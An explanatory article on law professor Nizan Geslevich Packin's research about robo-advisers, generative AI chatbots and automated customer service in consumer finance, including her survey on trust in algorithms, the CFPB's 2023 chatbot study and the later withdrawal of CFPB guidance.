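# Nizan Geslevich Packin on generative AI and chatbots in consumer finance

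## Who is Nizan Geslevich Packin, and how do chatbots enter consumer finance?

Nizan Geslevich Packin is a law professor who writes about financial regulation and technology. She holds posts at the University of Haifa in Israel and at Baruch College, part of the City University of New York, and writes opinion columns for *Forbes*. Since about 2016, she has often written about how ordinary customers are affected when software takes over work that bankers, advisers and loan officers used to do. Since 2023, the software she covers has included generative AI, such as ChatGPT, which produces new text or other content in response to requests.

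Packin has written far less about generative AI in finance than about the automation that preceded it. The work on generative AI consists mostly of a 2023 *Forbes* column, a public conversation about ChatGPT at Baruch in 2024 and a 2025 journal article, *Paywalling Humans*. It follows several years of work on robo-advisers, automated services that recommend or manage investments based on a customer's answers to set questions. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so Packin's earlier publications cannot be about it, though some of their arguments carry over.

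### From bank restructuring to financial technology

Packin worked in bankruptcy law before she turned to consumer protection. She clerked at Israel's Supreme Court, interned at the Federal Trade Commission (the US agency for competition and consumer protection) and practised for six years at the New York office of the law firm Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom, according to Baruch College's *Nizan Packin*. According to the University of Haifa, she worked in the firm's banking and corporate restructuring groups on matters including credit facilities and complex Chapter 11 cases, in which a company keeps operating while it reorganises its debts. She joined the law department of Baruch's Zicklin School of Business in 2013 and finished a doctorate in law at the University of Pennsylvania a year later. She is also deputy director of the Center for Cyber Law and Policy at Haifa, according to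 the university's staff page *Prof. Nitzan Geslevich Packin*.

Her first articles on finance grew out of her legal practice. In 2013 she criticised "living wills", the plans US law requires large banks to make for their own orderly failure, and in 2014 she wrote about big banks that escaped criminal charges. Around 2016 she began to focus on customers. With Yafit Lev-Aretz, a regular co-author, Packin wrote about technology companies acting as banks and about "social credit", by which they mean lenders' use of people's online social lives to judge whether they will repay. In 2017 they sent a submission on those risks to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that enforces federal consumer finance law. Their joint work on credit continued with articles in 2024 about scoring borrowers from cryptocurrency records.

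Automated advice is a separate strand of Packin's work, with columns from 2018 onwards and a 2020 article on why people stop seeking second opinions. A broader strand concerns how governments should treat unfamiliar technologies. Its main product is a 2024 article with Hadar Jabotinsky on blacklisting or banning such technologies, which Baruch College listed before publication under a narrower title, *Blocking as Regulating? Blacklisting Generative AI*. Packin's *Forbes* column, which goes back to at least November 2018, often includes parts of the academic studies, so a column and an article on the same theme usually make the same argument and should not count as two pieces of evidence.

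Packin told the American Society of the University of Haifa (ASUH, 2024) that she moved towards technology as the financial industry changed after the crisis of 2007–08. She acknowledged that personalised services can be cheap and available around the clock. But she warned that their biases are hard to trace, since the people who build these systems are biased, and that disclosures are either incomplete or too long to read. She added that even a consumer who read every contract would have no bargaining power. She was speaking about new technology in general and did not apply these points to any particular financial chatbot. In December 2025 she and Moran Ofir organised a conference at Haifa on financial regulation and technology, with one panel on AI in finance and another on the supervision of generative AI companies.

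### Three ways a customer meets AI

When a customer opens a bank's app to ask why a card payment failed, the reply may come from a chatbot, a program that converses with users and runs on either fixed rules or generative AI. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports that customer support is the most common customer-facing use of AI. The chat window carries the bank's logo. But as Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* points out, a technology company may have built the model, a data vendor may have assembled the training material, and a cloud company may own the servers.

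A chatbot that follows fixed rules mostly fails by not recognising the question and repeating itself. One built on generative AI can instead hallucinate, which means it presents a false statement as fact in fluent prose. Mills gives the examples of telling a customer something wrong and misreading a policy term. With either kind, the customer may also be unable to reach a member of staff, which is the complaint behind Packin's 2023 column and *Paywalling Humans*. Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, surveyed 4,073 American adults in September and October 2025. Of those who had dealt with a customer service chatbot at a financial firm, 36% reported a generally positive experience and 42% a negative one. For AI in fraud alerts, 70% were positive, so a general dislike of AI is unlikely to explain the chatbot result.

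Consumer law still applies when a bank uses software to talk to its customers. In the United States, the relevant ban covers unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices (UDAAP). Roughly, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by wider benefits. It is deceptive if it misleads a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision, and abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of, for instance, a customer's lack of understanding. Consumer Reports argues that a system that invents product features to keep a customer engaged may already break these rules.

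People also put financial questions to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, asking, for example, whether to clear a credit card balance before paying into a pension. A technology company runs the system, and there may be no bank, broker or adviser involved. Consumer Reports warns that the chatbots' fluent, tailored answers give an impression of expertise and personal attention that may be unwarranted. These chatbots also hallucinate, and there are no bank records to check their answers against. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* cites a report in *The Guardian* of answers from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot that would have let savers put £25,000 into an ISA, a British tax-free account with a £20,000 limit. A saver who acted on those answers would have broken the tax rules. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, a tendency known as sycophancy, which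 is a problem when the user's plan is a bad one. Mills notes that the big technology companies' public chatbots are outside the "regulatory perimeter", the set of activities that the FCA supervises.

A loan applicant may never talk to a chatbot. The lender runs a model that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay, and the applicant sees a form, then an approval, an interest rate or a refusal. Most such models are not generative. Lenders used statistical scoring and narrower kinds of machine learning long before ChatGPT, and much of what people write about "AI in credit" concerns those older systems. Their characteristic harm is disparate impact, in which a rule or model that is neutral on its face harms a protected group. For example, a model that never receives an applicant's race can still use another variable that correlates with it.

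US lenders must give refused applicants their reasons in an adverse-action notice. Consumer Reports doubts that the notice serves its purpose when a model weighs hundreds or thousands of variables, because a reason can be accurate without showing the applicant what to change. In its survey, 63% of respondents wanted a list of every factor and how much each one mattered. A lending model's mistakes are also harder to catch than a chatbot's. Anyone can look up the ISA limit, but a refused borrower has no ready way to learn how the model scored a similar applicant.

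Packin's writing touches on all of these, but unevenly. Her work on reaching a human being is relevant to the bank's chatbot, and her articles with Lev-Aretz are relevant to the credit model. Her closest earlier work to money advice from a general chatbot is on robo-advisers, which are rather different from such chatbots.

### How a robo-adviser differs from a chatbot

A robo-adviser starts with a questionnaire about the customer's age, income, savings, when they will need the money, and how they would feel about a 20% loss. Software turns the answers into a risk score and uses the score to choose from a limited menu of portfolios, ranging from mostly bonds to mostly shares. It then buys the funds and, as prices move, trades to restore the planned mix. Two customers with identical answers get the same portfolio. The firm or a regulator can go through the menu and check whether each result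 is sensible.

The drawback is that this approach is narrow. If the form has no question about credit card debt, the debt cannot affect the portfolio, even when paying it off would plainly be the better use of the money.

A user can tell a generative chatbot about card debt, a divorce and a sick parent in one message, without using a form or menu, and the reply can take all three into account. But the system generates each reply anew, and Mills points out that models may answer similar questions differently when the wording, context or settings vary. Nobody can check every possible answer in advance. The chatbot may also fail to ask for a fact that would have changed its advice.

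| | Robo-adviser | General generative chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer provides | Answers to set questions | Anything, in the customer's own words |
| What comes back | One of a limited menu of portfolios | Newly generated text |
| Same input, same result? | Normally yes | Not reliably |
| Who stands behind it | A registered investment firm | A technology company, often with no licensed adviser |

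The last row shows the legal difference. In the United States, the firm behind a robo-adviser registers as an investment adviser with the federal securities regulator or with a state, and it owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which means it must put their interests first. It may not quietly steer a client into a fund because that fund pays the firm more. Bobbi Rebell, a financial planner, told the Associated Press (2026) that "There's no AI that is a fiduciary", explaining that AI does not really know the client's life or ask all the questions.

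The conclusion is right about today's general chatbots, but the chatbot's lack of knowledge about the user cannot be the only reason. A robo-adviser may ask fewer questions than a talkative chatbot, yet the firm running it still owes a fiduciary duty. That duty comes from the firm's legal position, however much or little the software knows about the client. Lawmakers could therefore extend it, and Consumer Reports wants them to consider holding AI systems that give financial advice to fiduciary or similar standards.

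The two kinds of service are also converging. A registered adviser can offer its clients a generative chatbot, and the firm's duties still apply. Mills describes two investment platforms, Robinhood and Public, that let American customers connect their own AI agents and have them trade on set criteria. Such an agent does what a robo-adviser does, but there may be no firm responsible for its choices, as there is with a robo-adviser.

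### How many people ask a chatbot about money

Kemp reports in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* that 18% of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools for it, based on a Gallup poll from March and April 2026. About three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so those who used AI for it were about 13 or 14% of all adults. Only 3% of all adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise.

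The British figure is close. Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 people with everyday bank accounts in April 2026 for the FCA's *AI Consumer Research* (2026). Among those who did at least one personal finance task, such as budgeting or reviewing investments, 16% used AI to help. The two countries' figures are not strictly comparable, because the British question covered any "AI-enabled tool", a wider category than ChatGPT and its rivals. Of those who used AI, 72% had it summarise or explain something and 61% had it suggest what they should do. The second figure matters more for Packin's subject, since a suggestion about what to do with one's money is most of what people mean by advice.

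Yonder also asked what a person could do if investment advice from a general chatbot went wrong. There is no formal route to redress, and 40% of the whole sample knew this. People already using AI for their finances were no more likely to know it (39%), and were about twice as likely to believe in a protection that does not exist (41%, against 21% of the whole sample).

Other answers are more reassuring. Of the people who had used AI while shopping for a financial product, 62% to 80%, depending on the product, compared its advice with other information. Far fewer, 13% to 21%, spoke to a real person at a financial firm. These figures are self-reported and come from a group of 630, but they bear directly on the worry in Packin's 2020 article. These early users do seem to get second opinions, though mostly not from a human professional.

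### The works in order of date

The dates come from the publication lists of the University of Haifa and Baruch, except for *Paywalling Humans*, which appeared later.

Before ChatGPT:

- December 2018: a *Forbes* column, *Why We Still Want Humans, And Not (Just) Robots, To Invest Our Money*
- June 2019: *Why Investors Should Be Wary of Automated Advice*, *Wall Street Journal*
- December 2019: *Beware the Hazards of Robo Advisors*, *Bottom Line*
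- 2020: an article in the *N.Y.U. Journal of Legislation and Public Policy*, *Consumer Finance and AI: The Death of Second Opinions?*
- August 2022: *Artificial Intelligence Products Cannot Be Moral Agents*, *Toronto Star*, with Ori Freiman

After ChatGPT (November 2022):

- May 2023: *Automation's Hidden Costs: The Case Against A Paywalled Human Touch*, *Forbes*, with Freiman as co-author on Baruch's list
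- March 2024: *Chatting with the Future*, the public conversation at Baruch, with Yafit Lev-Aretz
- 2024: *Blacklisting or Banning Technologies that Scare Us*, *American University Law Review*, with Hadar Jabotinsky
- 2025: *Paywalling Humans*, journal article

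## What did Packin's earlier work find about trusting automated financial advice?

Packin published three columns about robo-advisers within a year. The first appeared in *Forbes* on 18 December 2018, according to the University of Haifa, under a title stating that "we still want humans" to invest our money. Three days later, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its first enforcement actions against robo-advisers, as McCoomb reported in *Be Careful What You Say* (2019). Two firms had made false statements about their products and published misleading advertising. One of them, Wealthfront, managed about $11 billion.

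Before her *Wall Street Journal* column of 14 June 2019, Packin ran a survey that found people had more confidence in investment advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. That result is somewhat at odds with the *Forbes* title. Wealth Professional's *Should investors shed their pro-robo bias?* quotes the column at length. Packin warned that programmers build their own biases into the software, consciously or not, so advice can be slanted even without a salesman. She also worried that people who defer to algorithms will shop around less and take fewer chances on promising start-ups. She wanted regulators to consider making providers disclose that their algorithms may be biased, and perhaps also what data and assumptions the algorithms use.

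The *Bottom Line* column of 16 December 2019 is the most practical of the three. Packin says Schwab's Intelligent Portfolios typically put 10% or more of a customer's money into gold and cash, whatever the customer's situation or risk tolerance. She adds that several robo-advisers can return quite different portfolios for the same goals and risk tolerance, and advises readers to get sample portfolios from a few of them before choosing. These points about the products hold whether or not customers trust them too much, and the claim about trust rests on the survey.

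### The survey of 800 people

In the survey described in *Consumer Finance and AI*, Packin (2020) gave 800 people in the United States one of four short scenarios each. She recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. In every scenario, the respondent has decided to put part of their savings into the stock market and has found a source of recommendations. The source was "a reputable stockbroker" for half of the respondents and "a reputable online automated investment advisor" for the other half. About half were investing 15% of their savings, and the rest 60%. Respondents then rated, on a five-point scale, how confident they were that they had got the best recommendation possible.

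The people with the automated adviser were more confident. Packin compared the two groups' average ratings with a t-test and reports a p-value of 0.00, which presumably means less than 0.005. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the type of adviser made no difference. She also ran regressions on the 404 people who answered the 15% question and the 373 who answered the 60% question. The preference held at both levels, and age, gender, class, race, politics and college education did not explain it.

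Packin's discussion of the results gives no average scores, and a p-value doesn't measure the size of the gap. With roughly 390 people in each group, and ratings that typically vary by about a point, a difference of a fifth of a point would produce a p-value of 0.005. So the gap is probably real, but it could be small.

Respondents then learned that the investment had fallen by 30%, and Packin asked how likely they were to use the same service again. She reports that the automated adviser still scored higher, but she gives the p-value inconsistently. She first lists it as 0.14, which is 14%, and then describes it as a probability of 0.14%, which would be a p-value of 0.0014. The lower figure would show that the preference survived the loss, while 0.14 would fall well short of the usual 5% standard and leave the finding unsupported. The finding appears without qualification in both the article's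 abstract and the *Wall Street Journal* column.

Packin's abstract refers to "outright mistakes by the algorithm", but the question doesn't support that description, even on the favourable reading. The 30% loss was not presented as the adviser's fault, and shares can fall that far after sensible advice.

The comparison has another weakness. Each respondent saw only one kind of adviser, so nobody chose between them, and the human was always a stockbroker. Packin notes that the public trusts bankers and business executives much less than nurses or doctors. Some of the gap may therefore come from distrust of brokers, and another group shown a "reputable financial planner" would have helped to separate that from trust in algorithms. In the *Wall Street Journal* column, she ruled out price as the explanation because nobody had told respondents that the algorithm was cheaper. They may have known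 anyway, but the question was about the quality of the recommendation, so she is probably right that price was not the main reason.

Packin concedes that Mechanical Turk workers are comfortable with technology and may already trust algorithms more than most people do. The *Bottom Line* column calls these workers "800 investors", but the article does not. LeCompte's *Automation Bias Among Individual Investors*, a summary of a March 2019 draft, adds that what people say in a survey may differ from what they do with their money.

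### Do people avoid algorithms or prefer them?

The claim that people stay loyal after a loss conflicts with the findings of *Algorithm Aversion*, a well-known 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. Packin describes its experiments in a footnote. Participants earned more money for better forecasts. After a practice round, they chose between making their own forecasts and relying on an algorithm. Most of those who had not seen the algorithm perform chose to rely on it. Those who had seen its results were significantly less likely to do so, even if its forecasts had been better than theirs. In later experiments, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

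Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people use advice from an algorithm more than advice from a person. Their tasks included guessing someone's weight from a photograph and forecasting which songs would be popular. They measured how far people moved towards the advice. For example, someone who guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 160 has moved halfway. Logg and colleagues also complain that others have cited the 2015 paper as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general, when it is about what happens after people see an algorithm make a mistake.

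The two sets of results are more compatible than their names suggest. Dietvorst's participants compared an algorithm with themselves after watching it make mistakes. Packin's respondents rated either an algorithm or a stranger without having seen either perform. Her first result therefore agrees with that of Logg and colleagues and extends it to investment advice. Her second result, about the 30% loss, is closest to what Dietvorst tested but goes in the opposite direction. It would need strong statistical support to outweigh Dietvorst's experiments, and its p-value is doubtful.

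Preferring an algorithm to a broker also does not mean trusting it too much. Logg and colleagues found that people favoured an algorithm's advice but still gave too little weight to advice in general. Automation bias, in the strict sense, means following a machine's recommendation even when there is reason to doubt it. Packin's own example fits that definition. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Despite evidence to the contrary, they had trusted a computer system that recorded it as a fighter. Her survey respondents, however, had no reason to doubt their hypothetical adviser until they heard about the loss.

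The legal scholar Woods takes the opposite side from Packin in *Robophobia*, which catalogues forms of bias against machines and proposes reforms to reduce the harm that bias does. If the bias extends to financial advice, warning people about algorithms could make things worse by scaring some of them off software that gives better advice than the person they would ask instead.

Recent surveys about AI in finance have also found much less trust than Packin did. Consumer Reports found that fewer than one in ten Americans completely trust financial companies to use AI responsibly. When asked to weigh benefits against risks, 38% thought the risks were greater and 39% were unsure. This does not refute Packin, because people can distrust an industry and still follow the answer on their screen. Her scenarios also called the adviser reputable, which removes one of the main reasons for distrust. But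 the survey answers give little sign that the public treats algorithms as a higher authority.

### From trust to fewer second opinions

Packin accepts that it is often rational to hand decisions to an algorithm, because it is cheap, quick and usually accurate. But she worries that people come to treat the results as almost scientific and stop checking them because it seems pointless. They then lose the habit of thinking critically, which she compares to a muscle that needs exercise.

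The survey did not test whether people stop seeking second opinions, the idea behind the article's subtitle, *The Death of Second Opinions?*. Its questions covered confidence and using the same service again, but not whether respondents would consult anyone else. Confident people plausibly check less, but that is an inference. Packin also cites a CFPB study of mortgage borrowers, many of whom do not compare lenders, which costs them an average of about $300 a year. Those borrowers do fail to get a second opinion, but hassle could explain that without any deference to algorithms. Most of the shoppers in the FCA's survey who used AI said they compared its advice with something else.

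The evidence that people lose the ability to think critically is even weaker. Packin cites research in which brain regions involved in navigation were less active when people followed directions than when they found their own way. Because this finding covers only brain activity during the task, it does not show a lasting loss, and navigation is very different from choosing a pension fund.

She also argues that a society which defers to algorithms will attempt fewer unlikely things, and that failing teaches people how to succeed. The figures she cites for this show only a small difference, with founders who have failed before succeeding 20% of the time and first-timers 18%. An individual saver may even be better off deferring to the algorithm. Packin mentions research on horse racing which found that people bet too much on long shots. A robo-adviser that keeps someone's retirement money out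 of long shots benefits them, even if society gains when somebody else backs an improbable start-up.

### Nudging people to ask again

One of Packin's two remedies is to prompt people to look further, with a "second opinion warning" explaining that different algorithms use different data or process the same data differently. She would also use what the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls hyper-nudging, which means steering people's choices with prompts that are personalised and updated using data about them. A user who tends to accept whatever appears on the screen would get more prompting than a sceptic.

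Experiments on second opinions suggest that this would have a drawback. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested what happens when people always see a second opinion next to an AI's recommendation. Participants relied on the AI less when it was wrong, but also when it was right. For investors, that would mean following fewer bad recommendations and ignoring more good ones. Whether they would benefit overall depends on how good the first adviser is, and customers of an excellent robo-adviser might do better without the warning.

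The availability of a second opinion may also change how the first adviser behaves. *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions*, by Sah and Loewenstein, reports four experiments in which advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they knew that a second opinion was available. The bias grew when they knew the second opinion was poor and shrank when they knew it was good. These advisers were people, but a firm decides how its software treats customers and could reason the same way. Telling customers only that other advisers exist might therefore do harm, while linking to a good one might help.

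Hyper-nudging is also an odd way to encourage independent thought. It works partly because users do not notice it, and it requires collecting data on how easily each customer gives in. Showing everyone the same plain warning avoids both problems, though a warning is easier to ignore.

### Does a second algorithm help?

Packin thinks the second opinion can come from another algorithm, provided that it uses different data and assumptions, and that this may sometimes be better than asking a human. She criticizes the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which lets people ask for human review of certain fully automated decisions. She argues that a reviewer who has seen the algorithm's answer will struggle to set it aside, just as jurors struggle to disregard evidence that a judge has told them to ignore. A firm could hide the answer from the reviewer, but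 if only refused applicants ask for a review, the reviewer can guess what it was.

A second algorithm helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Packin gives no figures for this. In a hypothetical case, two systems answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a payment is within a tax limit, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If $p$ is that error rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is $p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$.

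| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | They disagree | Chance of error when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 6.0% |
| 1 (always err together) | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Agreement between the two systems is very reassuring when their errors are independent, but if they always err together, the second system catches no errors and only creates false confidence.

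Because the two systems are equally reliable, each is right half the time when they disagree. A customer who chooses between them by tossing a coin is therefore wrong 10% of the time overall, the same as with one system (1% plus half of 18%, or 5.5% plus half of 9%). The second opinion improves the outcome only if the customer has a better way to choose, such as looking up the rule or asking a third system. If all three systems err independently, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. *Appellate Panels and Second Opinions* applies similar reasoning to courts. A judge who breaks a tie is no more likely to be right than the first judge was, so any gain comes from counting the votes.

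Robo-advisers recommend different portfolios to the same customer, but they can still share a bias. Bodie Associates (2018) claimed that almost all investment advice, from software or from people, leans towards shares. If so, a saver who already holds too many shares could consult three robo-advisers and a human without being warned by any of them.

General chatbots may be worse in this respect, because they are trained on much of the same public text and some of them run on the same underlying model. ChatGPT and Copilot, which has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, both missed the ISA limit, so checking one against the other would not have caught the mistake. This single example isn't enough to estimate the correlation.

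People are also bad at allowing for shared errors. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists treated an AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent when they were not. In terms of the table, that is like assuming a 1.2% chance of error when the true figure is 6%. (The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, so their mistakes did not all run in one direction.)

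So it would make sense to choose a second opinion that is likely to differ from the first. In *Doubting AI Predictions*, De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski propose a method for finding human experts who are likely to disagree with an algorithm's prediction. A similar method would serve Packin's purpose better than simply pointing customers to another robo-adviser.

### Algorithmic audits

Packin's other remedy is the algorithmic audit, in which outsiders examine an automated system for errors, bias or breaches of law without revealing the firm's trade secrets. She suggests opening audits to the public and paying people for the problems they find, as software companies pay "bug bounties" for security flaws. She also wants users to be able to see, as far as possible, what data and assumptions a result is based on. She admits that this may be hard, because programmers cannot always explain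 the decisions of a system that learns from data. She also acknowledges that audits had no standard procedure when she wrote.

An auditor can still learn a lot about a robo-adviser without an explanation of how it works, by filling in its questionnaire for a thousand invented customers and looking at the resulting portfolios. If nearly all of them hold 10% or more in gold and cash, the auditor can see that pattern without reading the code. This works less well on a generative chatbot, because its answers vary with the wording of the question.

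Audits also depend much less than nudges on the survey being right, because a badly designed portfolio harms customers whether they trust it blindly or picked it reluctantly. LeCompte doubts that intervention by experts would be better than letting people correct their own automation bias over time. That is a reasonable objection to nudging, but it is weaker against audits, because a customer who sees only one portfolio can't learn from experience that everyone else got the same gold and cash.

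## What does Packin say happens when chatbots replace people in customer service?

After a 2020 survey about people who are content to let software advise them, Packin turned to customer service and people who want to talk to somebody and can't. This work began with *Automation's Hidden Costs* (Freiman and Geslevich Packin, 2023), a column published on 22 May 2023 and subtitled "The Case Against a Paywalled Human Touch". The subtitle likens an employee who can fix a problem to an online newspaper article that only subscribers can read.

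Packin developed the idea without Freiman in a draft dated 19 April 2024. The final article appeared in *Theoretical Inquiries in Law*, volume 26, issue 1 (2025), among papers on AI and competition. Its abstract is nearly identical to the draft's, so she had probably settled on her argument by spring 2024.

*Paywalling Humans* (Packin, 2025) discusses phone menus, chatbots and virtual agents in customer service generally, not just at banks. The abstract doesn't mention generative AI. The article's connection to finance is the CFPB, one of the two agencies whose enforcement role Packin emphasises.

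### How a person becomes a paid extra

Packin's abstract says that firms automate and human service becomes a premium product. The steps between can be inferred. A bank sends every customer to a chat window or phone menu first. This settles some of the enquiries, so the bank needs fewer staff. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025), a paper on experiments with chatbot users, notes that better chatbots have already reduced the need for live operators. The bank then has to ration the remaining employees' time. It can make everyone wait, charge for calls, or reserve its staff for the customers who bring in the most money.

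Customers may not leave a bank that replaces people with chatbots, according to the CFPB's June 2023 study, *Chatbots in consumer finance*. People discover how good a bank's service is only after they have opened an account and something goes wrong, and by then switching is a nuisance. Borrowers don't choose their mortgage servicer (the company that collects the payments). The CFPB concluded that such firms have a strong incentive to automate even if service gets worse, and less reason to pass the savings on to customers.

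The evidence for the last step, the paywall, varies by industry. The Independent reports that some travel firms charge customers to speak to a person. Banks more often require a minimum level of wealth. The CFPB's *Consumer Information Requests to Large Banks and Credit Unions* (2023) observed that large institutions now generally reserve individual service for rich clients and leave other households to phone trees, websites and chatbots. Levesque (2024) describes the same pattern outside finance as "analog privilege", meaning that elites deal with people while AI handles everybody else. One of Levesque's examples is legal services, where the well-off get a human lawyer and others get a cheaper automated approximation.

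A ban on call charges would help the traveller, but not a bank customer who has no number to ring.

### Who loses most

Packin expects the harm to fall hardest on elderly, disabled and disadvantaged customers. Her abstract refers to case studies of the harm without naming them, but the logic is fairly clear. People who struggle with a chat window are more likely to need a person. Many of them also have low incomes, so they are less able to pay for one and unlikely to have large enough balances to get a personal banker.

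Some of the public comments the CFPB collected in 2022 fit this well. A legal aid group described low-income clients who had no internet access and could not afford the fees for paper account statements. Other comments are less relevant, such as a second group's account of disabled clients whose banks refused to give them account information because they had a lawyer. That is a bad policy, but it is unrelated to automation.

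Some people in these groups may gain. In 2023 the CFPB worried about customers with limited English, because a simple chatbot responds only to the right phrase. But Christian Terwiesch, a professor interviewed in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Fix What's Wrong with Customer Service?*, counts the removal of language barriers among the benefits of newer tools. A Spanish speaker may well do better with a generative chatbot than with an English-speaking call centre, and a deaf customer may prefer typing to a phone call. Whether a customer loses depends on the disability, the chatbot and how easy it is to reach a person instead.

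### The CFPB's study of bank chatbots

The CFPB published its study on 6 June 2023, two weeks after the *Forbes* column. By then, all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots. Most of the industry relied on simple chatbots that follow fixed rules, though some banks had begun to experiment with generative AI.

More than 98 million people used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The CFPB gives this as about 37% of the US population, but that figure is probably a share of adults, since 98 million is 29% of the country's roughly 333 million people.

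The CFPB writes that chatbots save $8 billion a year compared with human agents, or about $0.70 per interaction, but its source is a market research firm's July 2017 forecast of what chatbots would save by 2022. At that rate, saving $8 billion would take more than 11 billion conversations a year. Bank of America's chatbot, Erica, took about four years to reach its first billion, with nearly 32 million users. The forecast presumably covers far more than American banks, and it isn't evidence of how much any of them saved.

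The complaints are the most useful part of the study. One person received a collection notice for a debt they did not owe, and the collector's chatbot kept telling them to log in, though they had no account. Another had a credit card payment due that day, got stuck in a repetitive exchange with the virtual assistant and expected a late fee. The CFPB calls these repetitive exchanges with no route to a human "doom loops". A third customer asked a bank three times to open a dispute and was twice promised credit within 48 hours. That customer refers to "agents" throughout, so the failures may have been by people reading from a script.

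The study quotes eight complaints that show how customers can get stuck with a chatbot, but the CFPB doesn't estimate how often this happens. The CFPB cites a survey in which 78% of chatbot users ended up needing a person, but the figure comes from a *Forbes* article about holiday customer service, so it is a poor guide to banks. Consumer Reports' survey, in which negative experiences with financial firms' chatbots outnumbered positive ones, is better evidence of how common dissatisfaction is.

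Seven of the eight complaints also date from before the release of ChatGPT. They support Packin's general point about access to people, but they are weak evidence about generative AI. A generative chatbot would probably have understood the person with no account. It might also have hallucinated, but the CFPB's evidence for that risk comes from research on general chatbots, not from bank customers' complaints.

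### When a wrong answer breaks the law

In the CFPB's view, a bank has the same duties whether a person or a program replies. The bank may break the law if its chatbot gets information wrong that the law requires to be accurate, or fails to detect that customers are using their legal rights. For example, a customer who types "I never made this payment" may have started a legal deadline for the bank to investigate, even if the chatbot is programmed to look for the word "dispute". The bank must also protect any personal data the customer enters.

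In a post accompanying the study, the CFPB said that giving customers inaccurate information can be an unfair, deceptive or abusive practice (UDAAP), as it had already concluded about human customer service representatives. It had also found violations where firms failed to fix customers' problems with making payments or accessing their money. The case of the customer who couldn't pay the credit card bill is similar, but a chatbot that is only slow and irritating probably doesn't break the law.

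### What Packin would change

Packin wants technology to "augment rather than replace" human service. *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes a system like this at Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, in early 2024. When a customer complained, the AI read the order history and earlier messages, summarised the problem and drafted a solution that a human agent could send. The customer still dealt with a person, who had less to read.

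She also advocates a human in the loop, meaning a person who can review, correct or take over from an automated system. This is in slight tension with her 2020 article, in which she doubted that a human reviewer could set aside an algorithm's answer. The two positions are compatible if the person can do something the machine can't, such as cancel a fee or open a dispute, but less so if the employee just reads and approves the chatbot's reply. The Tuck article, whose title points to the same difficulty, covers Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu's research on AI that deals with customers directly while a human supervises, the reverse of the Taobao arrangement.

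Her remaining proposals are regulations to ensure fairness, transparency, accessibility and consent, and clear rules on how affordable human help must be. For a bank, transparency could mean telling customers that they are talking to software and how to leave the chat. Accessibility could mean a phone line for people who cannot use the app. Consent is harder to make meaningful, because customers have little choice when the chatbot is the only option. The abstract doesn't specify a maximum price or waiting time, which would largely determine the cost of an affordability rule.

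Packin relies on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the CFPB for enforcement. The FTC's founding statute excludes banks from its main power over unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC could pursue the debt collector whose chatbot went in circles, but her plan depends much more on the CFPB when the chatbot belongs to a bank.

### What remains of the CFPB's guidance

After Packin wrote the draft, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025 and announced that it would cut its enforcement to what the law strictly requires (Federal Register, 2025). It had no need to withdraw the chatbot study, which was never guidance because, according to an endnote, it imposes no obligations and interprets no law. The study is not listed as either rescinded or remaining in the law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated on 2 April 2026.

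| Document or law | What it does | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot study, June 2023 | Describes complaints and legal risks | Never binding |
| Accompanying post | Explains when bad service can be a UDAAP | Archived, with a warning that it may be outdated |
| Advisory opinion, October 2023 | Interprets section 1034(c) | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| Section 1034(c) of the Consumer Financial Protection Act | Requires large banks to answer customers' requests for account information in a timely manner | In force |
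| Ban on UDAAP | Forbids unfair, deceptive or abusive practices | In force |

The loss of the advisory opinion hurts Packin's argument most. Section 1034(c), which applies to banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets, had been in force since 2011, but the CFPB had never enforced it. The opinion held that a bank breaks this law if it sets conditions that unreasonably impede a request, and that charging a fee is likely to do so. Financial Services Perspectives (2024), a legal blog, advised large banks to check their chatbots' performance, because a question typed into one could well count as a request under the statute.

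This opinion was the closest US regulators came to a rule against the paywall, but it fell short of one. It protected access to information, and the CFPB accepted that banks could provide that information however they liked, so a bank whose chatbot produced the right statement would have complied.

The Regulatory Review's *What Does the CFPB's Mass Guidance Withdrawal Mean?* (2025) plays down the withdrawal, arguing that the statutes are the same and the withdrawn documents still largely reflect the best reading of them. That is convincing for inaccurate answers, since the ban on deception never depended on guidance, but less convincing for fees. The CFPB's new leadership correctly objects that section 1034(c) requires a timely answer and doesn't mention fees. A court could rule either way, and Packin's call for clear rules on affordability makes more sense if the existing law is this limited.

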